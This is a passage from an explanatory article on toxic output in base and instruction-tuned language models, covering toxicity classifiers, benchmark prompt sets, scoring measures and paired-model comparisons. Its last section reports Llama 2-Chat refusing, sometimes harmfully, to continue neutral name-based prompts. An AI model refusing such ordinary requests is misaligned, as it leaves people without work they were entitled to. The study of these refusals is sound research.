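# Toxicity in base and instruction-tuned language models

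## What is a toxic continuation, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one piece at a time, assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces and picking one. Developers usually build one in two stages. The first produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. The second produces an instruct or chat model, the kind used in products such as ChatGPT, which follows requests and usually avoids language its developer considers harmful. Base models are trained on enormous collections of web pages, including some with insults and slurs, and they sometimes generate abusive text, which researchers call *toxic degeneration*. To test whether the second stage reduces this, researchers give both versions of a model the same opening words, let each generate a continuation, and use a program to score the continuations for toxicity.

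### From base model to tuned model

Training a base model starts with splitting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. It does this by minimising the sum over all positions t of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. Predicting an obscene forum post well lowers this sum just as much as predicting an encyclopedia article well. A well-trained base model therefore continues a text in the same style, whether the text is an encyclopedia article or a forum quarrel.

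Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, uses the same objective as pretraining but different data. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model further to predict each answer given its request. After enough examples, the model tends to answer a request rather than continue its text.

Preference tuning instead uses pairs of candidate answers to the same request, with a judgement by a person or another model of which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher predicted rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer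 relative to that of the rejected one, measured against the model as it was before this round of training. Neither method has a built-in definition of toxicity, so the model learns civility from the data, when the judges prefer civil answers to abusive ones.

In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) sorted 62 models into base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models. They classed Llama 2 and Pythia as base models, Mistral-Instruct as instruction-tuned, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Zephyr as preference-tuned. The term "tuned model" covers any instruct or chat version of a base model, whichever kind of tuning it received.

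Most tuned models also use a chat template, a set of special markers around the text. One marker opens the user's message, another closes it, and a third shows where the model's answer begins. Developers put the same markers in the tuning data, which trains the model to produce an answer after them. A base model has no chat template and receives the bare text.

A base model given the invented half-sentence "The new neighbours moved in on Saturday, and by Sunday evening" may continue with "they had met half the street and borrowed two ladders." On a second run it may produce "the whole building was sick of their music", because it draws each token at random according to the probabilities. A chat model given the same words inside its template may also finish the sentence, or it may reply that this sounds like the start of a story and offer to write the rest. Researchers count all of these outputs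 as continuations and score them the same way, although an offer of help and the second half of a sentence are different kinds of text.

### Scoring a text for toxicity

A large test can produce hundreds of thousands of continuations, too many for a team to read, so researchers use a toxicity classifier, a program that takes in a text and returns a score from 0 to 1. They usually choose Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built to moderate comment sections. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe it as the de facto standard and report finding 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models.

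Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The definition concerns how a text comes across to a reader, not whether it is true or dangerous. Calm and polite instructions for a crime therefore need not be toxic, while harmless swearing often is. In an example from Jain and colleagues' results, the tuned model Tulu 2 continued a diary entry about a bad day at school with more swearing. Perspective gave the text a toxicity score of 0.93, while Llama Guard, a classifier for safety risks, gave it less than 0.01.

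A single request to the service contains a text and the names of the attributes to score, which can be toxicity itself or something narrower, such as insult, threat, profanity or identity attack. The service returns a score for each attribute. In Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a friendly greeting receives a low toxicity score and another sample comment receives 0.9. Studies of language models generally use only the toxicity score and count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher.

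*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model behind the newer versions of the service. The model reads text as raw bytes. Its first component weighs blocks of one to four neighbouring bytes against each other and combines them into units that resemble fragments of words. A stack of Transformer layers, the architecture that language models also use, processes these units, and a last layer produces a score between 0 and 1. The designers avoided a fixed vocabulary because abusive commenters misspell words on purpose and hide insults in emojis. They first trained the model to restore missing stretches of text, using web pages and a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. They then trained it to score toxicity on 38 million human-labelled examples, most of them in English.

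A toxicity score depends on both how raters label the training comments and how Jigsaw rescales the raw output. According to Google documentation reproduced by the third-party software project ModsysML, three to ten raters judge each training comment, and a comment that six out of ten call toxic gets the label 0.6. Without rescaling, the score would therefore estimate the share of readers who would object. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw rescales the output against a collection in which exactly half the texts are toxic. Real collections contain far fewer toxic texts. If only 1 per cent of the texts in a corpus were toxic, a text with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.9 on the balanced scale would have only about an 8 per cent chance of being toxic. Scores are therefore safer for comparing one set of texts with another than for stating how much toxic text a model produces.

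The classifier also has limitations that affect any comparison. For example, it ignores the conversation around a text, has changed over the years without version numbers, and, according to Hartmann and colleagues, scores only the first 501 characters. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to rerun the older tests with the original classifier.

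### Prompts cut from web pages

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) provides 100,000 prompts for language models to continue, so that a classifier can score the continuations. The prompts come from sentences in the OpenWebText Corpus, a collection of English web pages to which Reddit users had posted links. Gehman and colleagues scored the sentences with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each of four equal bands between 0 and 1, because toxic sentences are rare online and a plain random sample would have contained very few. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about twelve tokens long on average, as the prompt.

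Because the bands apply to whole sentences, a sentence from the top band can have a harmless beginning and an insult at the end. When Gehman and colleagues scored the two halves separately, they found a very slight negative correlation between them (r = −0.08), which indicates that the toxicity of a sentence is usually in only one half. Just under 22,000 of the prompts were themselves toxic, with scores of 0.5 or above, and about 77,000 were not.

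Gehman and colleagues ran these prompts through GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of the model CTRL, all base models. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Toxic prompts very often led to toxic text. More strikingly, half of the non-toxic prompts given to GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation among the 25, and the figure ranged from 44 to 60 per cent across all five models.

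A model can reach that figure even if far less than half of its text is toxic. If every continuation had the same independent 2.7 per cent chance of being toxic, a prompt would have even odds of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. The risk is modest for someone who types a single sentence into such a model, but not for a company whose model handles millions of sentences.

Some innocuous prompts were much more likely than others to lead to toxic text. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts from which each of the five models generated at least one text that scored 0.9 for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". This fits the way a base model works, since a quotation mark signals speech, and quoted speech on web pages includes a good deal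 of swearing. Even without a prompt, the worst of 100 texts generated by each model could be expected to score above 0.5.

Those prompts were short and only in English. PolygloToxicityPrompts extends the method to 425,000 prompts, 25,000 in each of 17 languages. The languages are those on Jigsaw's list for Perspective, except Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Jain and colleagues collected more than 100 million documents from two large collections of web text, mC4 and The Pile, and scored each document with Perspective. For each language, they drew 6,250 documents from each of the four toxicity bands. They then split each of these documents in half by character count, because languages such as Japanese put no spaces between words. A prompt can therefore end mid-word. As in the earlier dataset, the bands are based on the whole document's score, so a prompt may be more or less toxic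 than its band indicates.

Prompts made from whole documents average about 400 tokens, compared with twelve in RealToxicityPrompts, giving the model several paragraphs from which to pick up a tone.

The top toxicity bands were hard to fill because the compilers of mC4 had already removed pages that contained words from a list of obscenities. In nine of the languages, including French, Arabic and Polish, fewer than one document in 10,000 still counted as toxic. Jain and colleagues filled the gap with machine translation. About 70,000 prompts, roughly a sixth of the dataset, are translations of toxic documents from other languages, although the paper describes the collection as naturally occurring. The toxicity scores of originals and translations correlate at 0.725, so a translated prompt is usually about as toxic as its source, but there are many exceptions.

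Llama Guard flagged about 8,300 of the English prompts as unsafe, and placed 7,823 of those under sexual content and only 351 under violence and hate. A low score on this test may therefore reflect how a model handles pornographic web text more than how it handles racist abuse.

Jain and colleagues measured toxicity on a smaller sample of 5,000 prompts per language. Each model generated ten continuations per prompt, each up to 512 tokens long. Tuned models received the prompts in the template their documentation required, with no further instruction to continue the text or behave well. They also ran without the separate safety filters that companies often place around public chatbots.

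### From scores to a single number

A test of this kind yields several scores for every prompt, and researchers condense them in different ways. Let N be the number of prompts, K the number of continuations per prompt, and sₚᵢ the score of the i-th continuation of prompt p. Average Toxicity (AT) is the mean of all the scores:

AT = (1/N) Σₚ (1/K) Σᵢ sₚᵢ

Expected Maximum Toxicity (EMT) keeps only the worst continuation of each prompt and averages those:

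EMT = (1/N) Σₚ maxᵢ sₚᵢ

Empirical Probability (EP) is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more:

EP = (1/N) × (number of prompts p for which maxᵢ sₚᵢ ≥ 0.5)

Gehman and colleagues introduced expected maximum toxicity (EMT) and empirical probability (EP) for their prompts. Jain and colleagues report both, along with average toxicity (AT). Some studies instead use the toxicity rate, which is the share of all continuations that score above a threshold, usually 0.5.

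Suppose a base model and its tuned version each generate three continuations of two prompts, with these invented scores:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | AT | EMT | EP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Tuned model | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| Fall | | | 50% | 32% | 50% |

AT halves because the six scores add up to 2.4 for the base model and 1.2 for the tuned one. That sum includes every continuation, even the mild ones. For example, prompt B's worst continuation scores 0.8 for both models, but the prompt's average drops from 0.5 to 0.3 because the tuned model's other two continuations are milder.

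EMT does not reflect that improvement because it uses only the score of each prompt's worst continuation. The worst score for prompt A falls from 0.6 to 0.15 and the worst score for prompt B does not change, so their average falls by just under a third.

EP depends only on whether each prompt's worst score is above or below 0.5. Tuning moves prompt A's worst score below 0.5 but leaves prompt B's above it, so EP falls from two prompts in two to one in two. It falls by the same proportion as AT only by coincidence. If the tuned model's worst continuation of prompt B had scored 0.49 instead of 0.8, EP would have fallen by 100 per cent, to zero, while AT would have fallen by 63 per cent and EMT by 54 per cent. In the original example, the toxicity rate falls from two continuations in six to one in six.

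So a claim that tuning "halves toxicity" means little without the name of the measure, because different measures can rank two models in opposite order. On prompts in the languages with the most available text, Jain and colleagues measured a lower AT for Aya101, a multilingual tuned model, than for GPT-3.5-Turbo (0.179 against 0.197), but a higher EP (0.340 against 0.264) and a higher EMT. This happens when one model's ten continuations of a prompt vary more than the other's. Aya101's continuations are milder on average but more often include a toxic one.

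EMT and EP also grow with the number of samples, because one more continuation can raise the maximum for a prompt but never lower it. When Gehman and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 without a prompt, the expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. An EMT from their study, which used 25 continuations per prompt, is therefore not comparable with one from Jain and colleagues, who used ten. AT does not systematically change with the number of samples, though a small sample still makes it less precise.

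AT also has a weakness at the low end of the scale, because harmless text rarely scores exactly zero. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 has an AT of 0.076 on the German, English, Spanish and French prompts, but only about one prompt in 200 led to at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or above. Most of that 0.076 must come from text that hardly anyone would call toxic. When a tuned model's AT is already this low, a ratio of two ATs understates how rare clearly toxic output has become.

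To judge whether a difference in means is large, researchers often report Cohen's d, the difference divided by the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of scores:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s, where s = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2) for two sets of equal size

A d near 0.2 is considered small and one near 0.5 medium. Standard deviations around 0.2 are common in Jain and colleagues' results, so a fall in AT from 0.30 to 0.20 would typically give a d of about 0.5. The two models' scores would still overlap a great deal, and many continuations from the tuned model would be more toxic than many from the base model.

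None of these statistics can isolate the effect of tuning when two models also differ in other ways. Pythia and GPT-3.5-Turbo, for instance, also differ in size and training text. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing a base model with the tuned model made from it, such as Llama 2 with Llama 2-Chat.

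## How much less toxic are tuned models than their base versions?

Tuned models usually generate less toxic text than their base versions. Among published pairs, the reduction ranges from none to almost all of the measured toxicity, and the same pair can show a modest reduction in one test and a near-total one in another.

### Four pairs of small models

The most direct comparison is the first of three experiments in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024). The other two examine what happens when people fine-tune a tuned model again. The researchers chose small open models, partly because many people who adapt such models lack the computing power for large ones. They took two generations each from Google, Meta and Microsoft, but Microsoft had not released base versions of its Phi models. That left four pairs: Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B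 from Meta, and Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B from Google. The number before the B is the size in billions of parameters.

The test used 2,400 prompts. A thousand were a random sample from RealToxicityPrompts. Another thousand came from prompts in the same dataset that scored above 0.75 for "severe toxicity", a separate Perspective attribute for very aggressive language. The last 400 came from the Compositional Evaluation Benchmark, a collection for testing bias, with 100 prompts each on race, gender, age and religion.

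Each model generated one continuation of at most 50 tokens per prompt at temperature 0, a setting that removes randomness by always choosing the most probable token. The test could therefore miss a model that produces abusive text once in twenty tries, whereas EMT and EP over many samples would detect the problem.

Hawkins and colleagues scored continuations with a hate-speech classifier instead of Perspective. The classifier is the default toxicity measure in a popular evaluation library from Hugging Face. Its definition of toxicity, "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics" such as ethnic origin or religion, is narrower than Jigsaw's, which also covers an obscene rant at nobody in particular. They counted a continuation as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

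| Pair | Base, all prompts | Tuned, all prompts | Relative fall | Severe prompts | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 32% | 15.2% → 7.8% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 47% | 14.0% → 7.2% | 2.1% → 1.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 78% | 8.7% → 1.5% | 1.3% → 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 91% | 10.4% → 1.1% | 1.5% → 0.2% |

All four tuned models had lower overall toxicity rates than their base versions. The base models' rates were fairly similar, between 5.0 and 9.2 per cent, but the tuned models' rates differed by a factor of ten. Most of the difference between these four chat models seems to come from what each developer did after pretraining. Llama-2-7B-chat had a higher rate than the untuned Gemma-2B, so a chat model from one family can be more toxic than a base model from another. In both families the newer generation had the larger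 drop, but two generations from each of two companies are too few to call that a trend. The paper discloses that Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, part of the company that makes Gemma, during the research.

To check whether the drops were real, Hawkins and colleagues compared the raw scores with a Bayesian method called BEST. For each model j, it treats the scores as draws from a t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails:

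yᵢⱼ ~ t(ν, μⱼ, σⱼ)

Here yᵢⱼ is the score of model j's i-th continuation, μⱼ is the centre of that model's scores, σⱼ is their spread and ν sets how heavy the tails are. The method starts from weak assumptions about μ and σ and works out which values of μ₁ − μ₂ are plausible given the data. If that range excludes zero, the difference is called "credible". They preferred this to an ordinary significance test because anyone can generate enough text to make a trivial difference significant, and because a cut-off at 0.5 discards information.

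All four differences were credible. But because of its heavy tails, the method treats a few very high scores as outliers, so when more than 90% of continuations are harmless, μ mostly reflects the harmless ones. A credible difference in μ is therefore weak evidence about how often a model generates abuse. The toxicity rates measure that frequency directly, and even the smallest drop, Llama 2's 2.9 percentage points, is nearly four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation.

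### Where the drop comes from, and where it is missing

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of prompts. Multiplying the percentages by the size of each subset gives 220 toxic continuations for Llama 2's base model and 150 for its chat version, a fall of 70. On the severe prompts, the fall was 74. The chat model generated six more toxic continuations than the base model on the random prompts and two fewer on the 400 prompts about social groups. All of Llama 2's improvement therefore comes from prompts that already contained severe abuse. In the other three pairs, such prompts account for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the fall.

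Severe prompts make up 42 per cent of this test but a tiny share of what most people type. On the random prompts, the base models had toxicity rates of only 1.3 to 2.2 per cent, which left less room for improvement. Three of the four tuned models still cut the rate by half or more. Even the random prompts are rougher than ordinary text, because RealToxicityPrompts contains a much larger share of toxic sentences than the web.

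The tuned model had a lower rate than its base version in 20 of the 24 comparisons (four pairs on six subsets) and a higher rate in the other four. Three of those four were for Llama 2, whose rate rose from 2.2 to 2.8 per cent on random prompts, from 11 to 12 per cent on race and from 7 to 15 per cent on gender. The fourth was for Llama 3.1, whose rate rose from 4 to 9 per cent on religion.

The rise on random prompts could easily be chance, since it is only six continuations in a thousand, with a standard error of about seven in a thousand.

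The toxicity rate on gender prompts more than doubled after tuning, from 7 toxic continuations to 15, but with only 100 prompts this could be chance. If tuning made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from just below zero to about 17 percentage points. The table also contains 16 comparisons on social groups, so we would expect one or two to be this uneven by chance.

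This calculation treats the two sets of continuations as unrelated, although both models received the same 100 prompts. McNemar's test, which is designed for matched data, counts only the prompts on which the two models differed. If all seven prompts that led the base model to toxic text did the same to the chat model, the models differed on eight prompts, and only the chat model produced toxic text on those eight. The probability of a result this lopsided by chance is under 1 per cent. If none of the seven overlapped, it is 13 per cent. The rise is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if at least five of the seven overlapped, and the number that did cannot be determined from the published rates. A new test that treated the two sets as separate would need around 240 prompts per model for a good chance of detecting a gap of this size.

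So there is no firm evidence that tuning made Llama 2 worse on gender. There is also no sign that it made Llama 2 better on social groups in general. Across the four subsets, the base model generated 46 toxic continuations and the chat model 44. The same total fell from 26 to 17 for Llama 3.1, from 19 to 6 for Gemma and from 39 to 2 for Gemma 2. Llama 3.1's rise on religion, from 4 to 9 in 100, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25, Fisher's test).

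### A pooled average and the pairs inside it

Jain and colleagues tested far more models, 62 in all, and compared groups of models by average toxicity (AT). Base models had the highest AT, 0.281. They differed from instruction-tuned models by a Cohen's d of 0.40 and from preference-tuned models by 0.43. The two tuned groups hardly differed from each other (d = 0.02).

These are small to medium differences. If the scores followed bell curves, a d of 0.40 would mean that a random continuation from a base model scores higher than a random one from an instruction-tuned model about 61 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if the groups were identical. Toxicity scores do not follow bell curves, so this is only a rough guide to how much the groups overlap.

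The figure of 0.40 does not measure the effect of tuning alone, because the groups contain different models. About half of the base models belong to the Pythia family, which has no tuned version in the test. Six of the eight Pythia models have an AT above the base average, so they raise that average. The Pythia models also received only English prompts, while Llama 2 received prompts in five languages. About a dozen Archangel models in the tuned groups distort the comparison in the other direction, because they still have an AT between 0.27 and 0.29. Researchers made these models from the first generation of Llama to compare methods of preference tuning, and their base versions are also missing from the test.

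The results include several pairs of a base model and its own tuned version, and the difference in toxicity varies much more across these pairs than the pooled figure suggests. In the table below, d is calculated from the published means and standard deviations. The prompts are in German, English, Spanish and French, except for MPT-7B, which had only English prompts.

| Base model → tuned version | AT | Change in AT | EP | d |
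|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B → Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.298 → 0.076 | −74% | 0.507 → 0.005 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.271 → 0.093 | −66% | 0.481 → 0.007 | 1.2 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B → StableLM 2 Zephyr | 0.303 → 0.173 | −43% | 0.476 → 0.293 | 0.6 |
| Mistral 7B → Mistral 7B Instruct (v0.1) | 0.273 → 0.184 | −33% | 0.460 → 0.344 | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B → Zephyr 7B beta | 0.273 → 0.220 | −19% | 0.460 → 0.324 | 0.3 |
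| MPT-7B → MPT-7B-Instruct | 0.285 → 0.287 | +1% | 0.443 → 0.452 | 0.0 |

MPT-7B-Instruct shows most clearly that tuning does not automatically reduce toxicity. MosaicML trained it to follow instructions, but its text is about as toxic as the base model's on every measure, with AT and EP slightly higher and EMT slightly lower. Mistral 7B appears twice because two organisations tuned it. Mistral AI's version lowered AT by a third and Hugging Face's Zephyr lowered it by a fifth, but Zephyr did better on EP. Because both versions started from the same model, only the tuning and the accompanying chat template can explain the differences between them.

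Studies also differ on how much less toxic Llama 2 7B is after tuning. Hawkins and colleagues measured a fall of 32 per cent, all of it on severe prompts. Jain and colleagues measured a fall of 66 per cent in AT, and a fall in EP from nearly half of all prompts to fewer than one in a hundred. Meta's own report on Llama 2, which used another set of prompts, also found a rate near zero for the chat model. The rankings differ too. Llama 2 7B Chat has the highest rate of the tuned models in the Hawkins study, whereas Llama 2 13B Chat has the lowest AT of all 62 models in the Jain study.

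These studies used the same published weights for the 7B pair, so the disagreement must come from the tests. One test took the most likely 50 tokens after a short prompt and checked for hatred of particular groups. The other sampled ten continuations of up to 512 tokens after prompts of several hundred tokens and checked for rudeness of any kind. The tests differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. A percentage reduction therefore depends on both the pair of models and the test, and is a poor guide to results on another test.

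### Harmless and toxic prompts

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (January 2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested seven open models, including the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. These four models date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers used two groups of prompts from the DecodingTrust safety tests, one likely to elicit toxic text and one unlikely to, and scored the continuations with Perspective.

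Zhang and colleagues report EMT and a "toxicity probability", which they describe as the average toxicity score written as a percentage. That description cannot be right, because the base version of Llama 3.1 has a toxicity probability of 98.75 per cent on toxic prompts and an EMT of 0.84, and an average over all continuations cannot exceed the average of the most toxic ones. The figures make sense as EP. All seven percentages for harmless prompts also correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 1,200, which is expected for a share of prompts but not for an average score. The table below therefore lists them as EP.

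| Pair | EP, harmless prompts | EMT, harmless prompts | EP, toxic prompts | EMT, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → Instruct | 20.3% → 2.6% | 0.35 → 0.22 | 98.8% → 62.8% | 0.84 → 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B → Instruct | 21.7% → 4.7% | 0.35 → 0.19 | 99.5% → 79.3% | 0.86 → 0.66 |

After harmless prompts, toxic continuations became rare. EP fell by 87 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 78 per cent for Mistral. After toxic prompts, EP fell by only 36 and 20 per cent, and both Instruct models still generated at least one toxic continuation for most prompts. But in percentage points, Llama 3.1 improved twice as much on the toxic prompts (36 points against 18), because its base model had generated at least one toxic continuation for nearly all of them. For predicting whether a chatbot will insult its users, the first column is more relevant if they are polite and the third if they are hostile.

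The two base models mostly continued in the tone of the prompt, as expected of models trained to continue text. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger sample, though it was weaker in tuned models. The correlation between the toxicity of a prompt and that of its continuation was 0.65 for base models, 0.44 for instruction-tuned models and 0.49 for preference-tuned models.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, after toxic prompts, the Instruct models scored lower on all of Perspective's narrower attributes, with marked drops in profanity, insults and severe toxicity. Scores for flirtation stayed relatively high. Zhang and colleagues do not report the number of continuations per prompt. Since EP rises with that number, their percentages are useful only for comparing models within the study.

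Absolute toxicity rates for the same model can vary widely between tests. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B failed on 14 per cent of the severe prompts used by Hawkins and colleagues and on almost 99 per cent of DecodingTrust's toxic prompts. The Instruct version had an overall rate of 4.1 per cent in the Hawkins study. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reported a rate of 39.5 per cent for the Instruct version, on prompts chosen as a stress test from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. Three other tuned models in that study, two from Meta and one from Alibaba, had rates between 34 and 38 per cent. The study included no base models, so these rates don't show how much tuning reduced toxicity. A rate of 39.5 per cent would be a large improvement on a base rate of 80 per cent, but almost none on a base rate of 40 per cent.

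### Newer models, and models without a public base

Most of these pairs are two or more years old, and paired figures for newer models are scarce because developers tend to report the safety of the model they want people to use. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, compares the model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and in its final form, but its safety tables leave out the base model. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, gives RealToxicityPrompts results for its tuned models, but it scored them with Llama Guard 3 instead of Perspective, so they are hard to compare with the older results.

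The most recent evidence agrees with the results from the older pairs. *How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026), a paper on safety training in many languages, measured toxicity at successive stages of training in several model families, including Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. According to its summary, base models are "permissive and toxic" and hardly ever refuse a request, while their instruction-tuned counterparts refuse reliably. This extends the finding to Apertus-8B, a model released in 2025, although a model that tends to refuse requests does not necessarily have a low toxicity score.

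Researchers can now find at which stage the toxicity rate changes by giving the same prompts to a base model and to the version after each main stage of tuning. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) released all of these versions for the second generation of the Swiss models, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter models would be especially useful because the largest pair compared above has 13 billion.

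The most capable models cannot be compared with their base versions because, as Xu and colleagues note, they are available only through their developers' own interfaces. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish base weights for the flagship GPT, Claude and Gemini models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes davinci-002, an old OpenAI model, as the last available model in its family not trained with reinforcement learning. Some developers of open models also withhold the base version, as Microsoft did with the Phi models that Hawkins and colleagues wanted to include.

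Outsiders can measure how toxic the text from such a product is, but not how much of its good behaviour comes from tuning, because a low toxicity rate might also reflect cleaner pretraining data or a filter that blocks bad answers. Comparing the product with another company's base model would have the same problem as the pooled average. The developers have the base models and could run the paired test themselves, but the public would have to trust the result they reported.

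Even an open base model may no longer be a clean baseline for measuring the effect of tuning. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* points out that developers may have trained recent base models, such as Llama and Mistral, partly on text from other language models. Since chatbots now write a good deal of the web, a base model can pick up some of their politeness before tuning. Tuning would then reduce its toxicity less than it reduced an older model's, even if the two tuned models were equally civil.

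## How much of the measured drop is a real change in behaviour?

Two research teams tested Llama-2-7B and its chat-tuned version and got very different results. In *Llama 2*, Meta's report on the models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) classed 21.25 per cent of the base model's continuations as toxic and 0.00 per cent of the chat model's. Hawkins and colleagues found 9.2 per cent for the base model and 6.3 per cent for the chat model, a drop of about a third.

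Meta's test gave a higher rate than the other test for the base model but a lower one for the chat model. A test that was simply harsher would have given higher rates for both, so some feature of the tests must affect base and tuned models differently. The possible causes are the chat template, refusals, the length and variety of the answers, and the classifier's mistakes. There is good evidence that tuned models produce less open abuse, but refusals and hostility that the classifier misses can make the change look more thorough than it is.

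### One pair, two tests

Meta tested four sizes of Llama 2 and two other open model families, MPT and Falcon. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups.

| Model | Toxic continuations, base | Toxic continuations, tuned | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT 7B | 22.32% | 16.33% | 27% |
| Falcon 7B | 14.53% | 7.89% | 46% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.25% | 0.00% | 100% |
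| Llama 2 13B | 26.10% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Llama 2 34B | 21.19% | 0.02% | over 99% |
| Llama 2 70B | 24.60% | 0.01% | over 99% |

All six tuned models had lower toxicity rates than their base versions, but the drops were much smaller outside Llama 2. These smaller drops also depend on the test. MPT's tuned version was 27 per cent less toxic than its base version here, but Jain and colleagues found it no less toxic.

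Differences in decoding, the way a model picks each token, are unlikely to explain the disagreement about Llama 2. Hawkins and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which makes a model always pick the most probable token. Meta used a temperature of 0.1 and limited the choice to the most probable tokens that together held 90 per cent of the probability. A model nearly always picks the most probable token at that temperature too.

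The short length of the continuations is also unlikely to explain the drop. Hawkins and colleagues stopped each one after 50 tokens, or roughly 40 English words, which leaves little room for abusive text. But Jain and colleagues let the same chat model write up to ten times as much and still found almost no toxic text.

The prompts probably matter more. Nearly half of the Hawkins prompts contained severe abuse from the web, and those prompts led to 78 of the chat model's 150 toxic continuations. But the chat model also had a toxicity rate of 2.8 per cent on the random prompts, so severe prompts can't be the whole explanation.

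The two teams also used different classifiers, both versions of the RoBERTa language model but trained on different data. A hate-speech classifier may flag a civil sentence because it names a group. This could have affected the Hawkins test, where the chat model's highest rate, 15 per cent, was on prompts about gender. Reading those 15 continuations would show whether they were abusive or merely about women.

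### The chat template

The remaining difference is the chat template. Without its markers, a half-sentence looks less like a user's message and more like the web pages from pretraining, so a chat model may continue it much as its base version would.

Jain and colleagues used each model's own template. Hawkins and colleagues do not mention a template in their paper, but their published code would show whether they used one. Their Llama 2 results are roughly what one would expect without a template. Across the 1,400 prompts outside the severe set, the chat model's rate was 5.1 per cent and the base model's was 4.9 per cent.

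The template can't be a general explanation of the drop, although some models may depend on it far more than others. If every model was tested without its template, the two tuned Gemma models still had rates 78 and 91 per cent lower than their base versions, so most of the improvement in Gemma did not depend on it. If every model was tested with its template, a missing template can't explain the high figure for Llama 2.

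There is separate evidence that the text around a prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its parameters. While developing Llama 2-Chat, Touvron and colleagues put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of prompts that people had written to provoke bad answers. The answers then received higher scores from Meta's safety reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people would judge safe. Many chat templates include a place for such an instruction. When a study gives the instruction to the tuned model but not to the base model, the measured drop combines the effects of tuning and the instruction.

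The distinction matters to programmers who download the model and feed it raw text, but hardly to a chatbot's users, because the company's software adds the template to everything they type.

### Refusals

A chat model may refuse to continue a toxic prompt. The classifier gives the refusal a low score, and the study counts it the same as a civil continuation. This is a real improvement for the user, who reads no abuse, but a refusal doesn't show how the model writes when it does continue a text.

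In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) examined how often Llama 2-Chat refuses and what it writes when it does. They took hateful examples from ToxiGen, identified the stereotype in each, and wrote a neutral half-sentence that touched on it. A sentence linking Arabs to terrorism became "Mohammed got into the plane to". The prompts contain no insults and indicate groups only through personal names, which are associated with ten groups or, for comparison, with White Americans.

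The researchers ran 1,792 prompts three times on each of four models. Two people labelled each of the 21,504 outputs, and a third settled disagreements.

| Model | Harmless answer | Harmful answer | Harmless refusal | Harmful refusal | Partial or failed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 91% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 74% | 0% | 19% | 3% | 4% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 75% | 0% | 17% | 3% | 5% |
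| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 55% | 0% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

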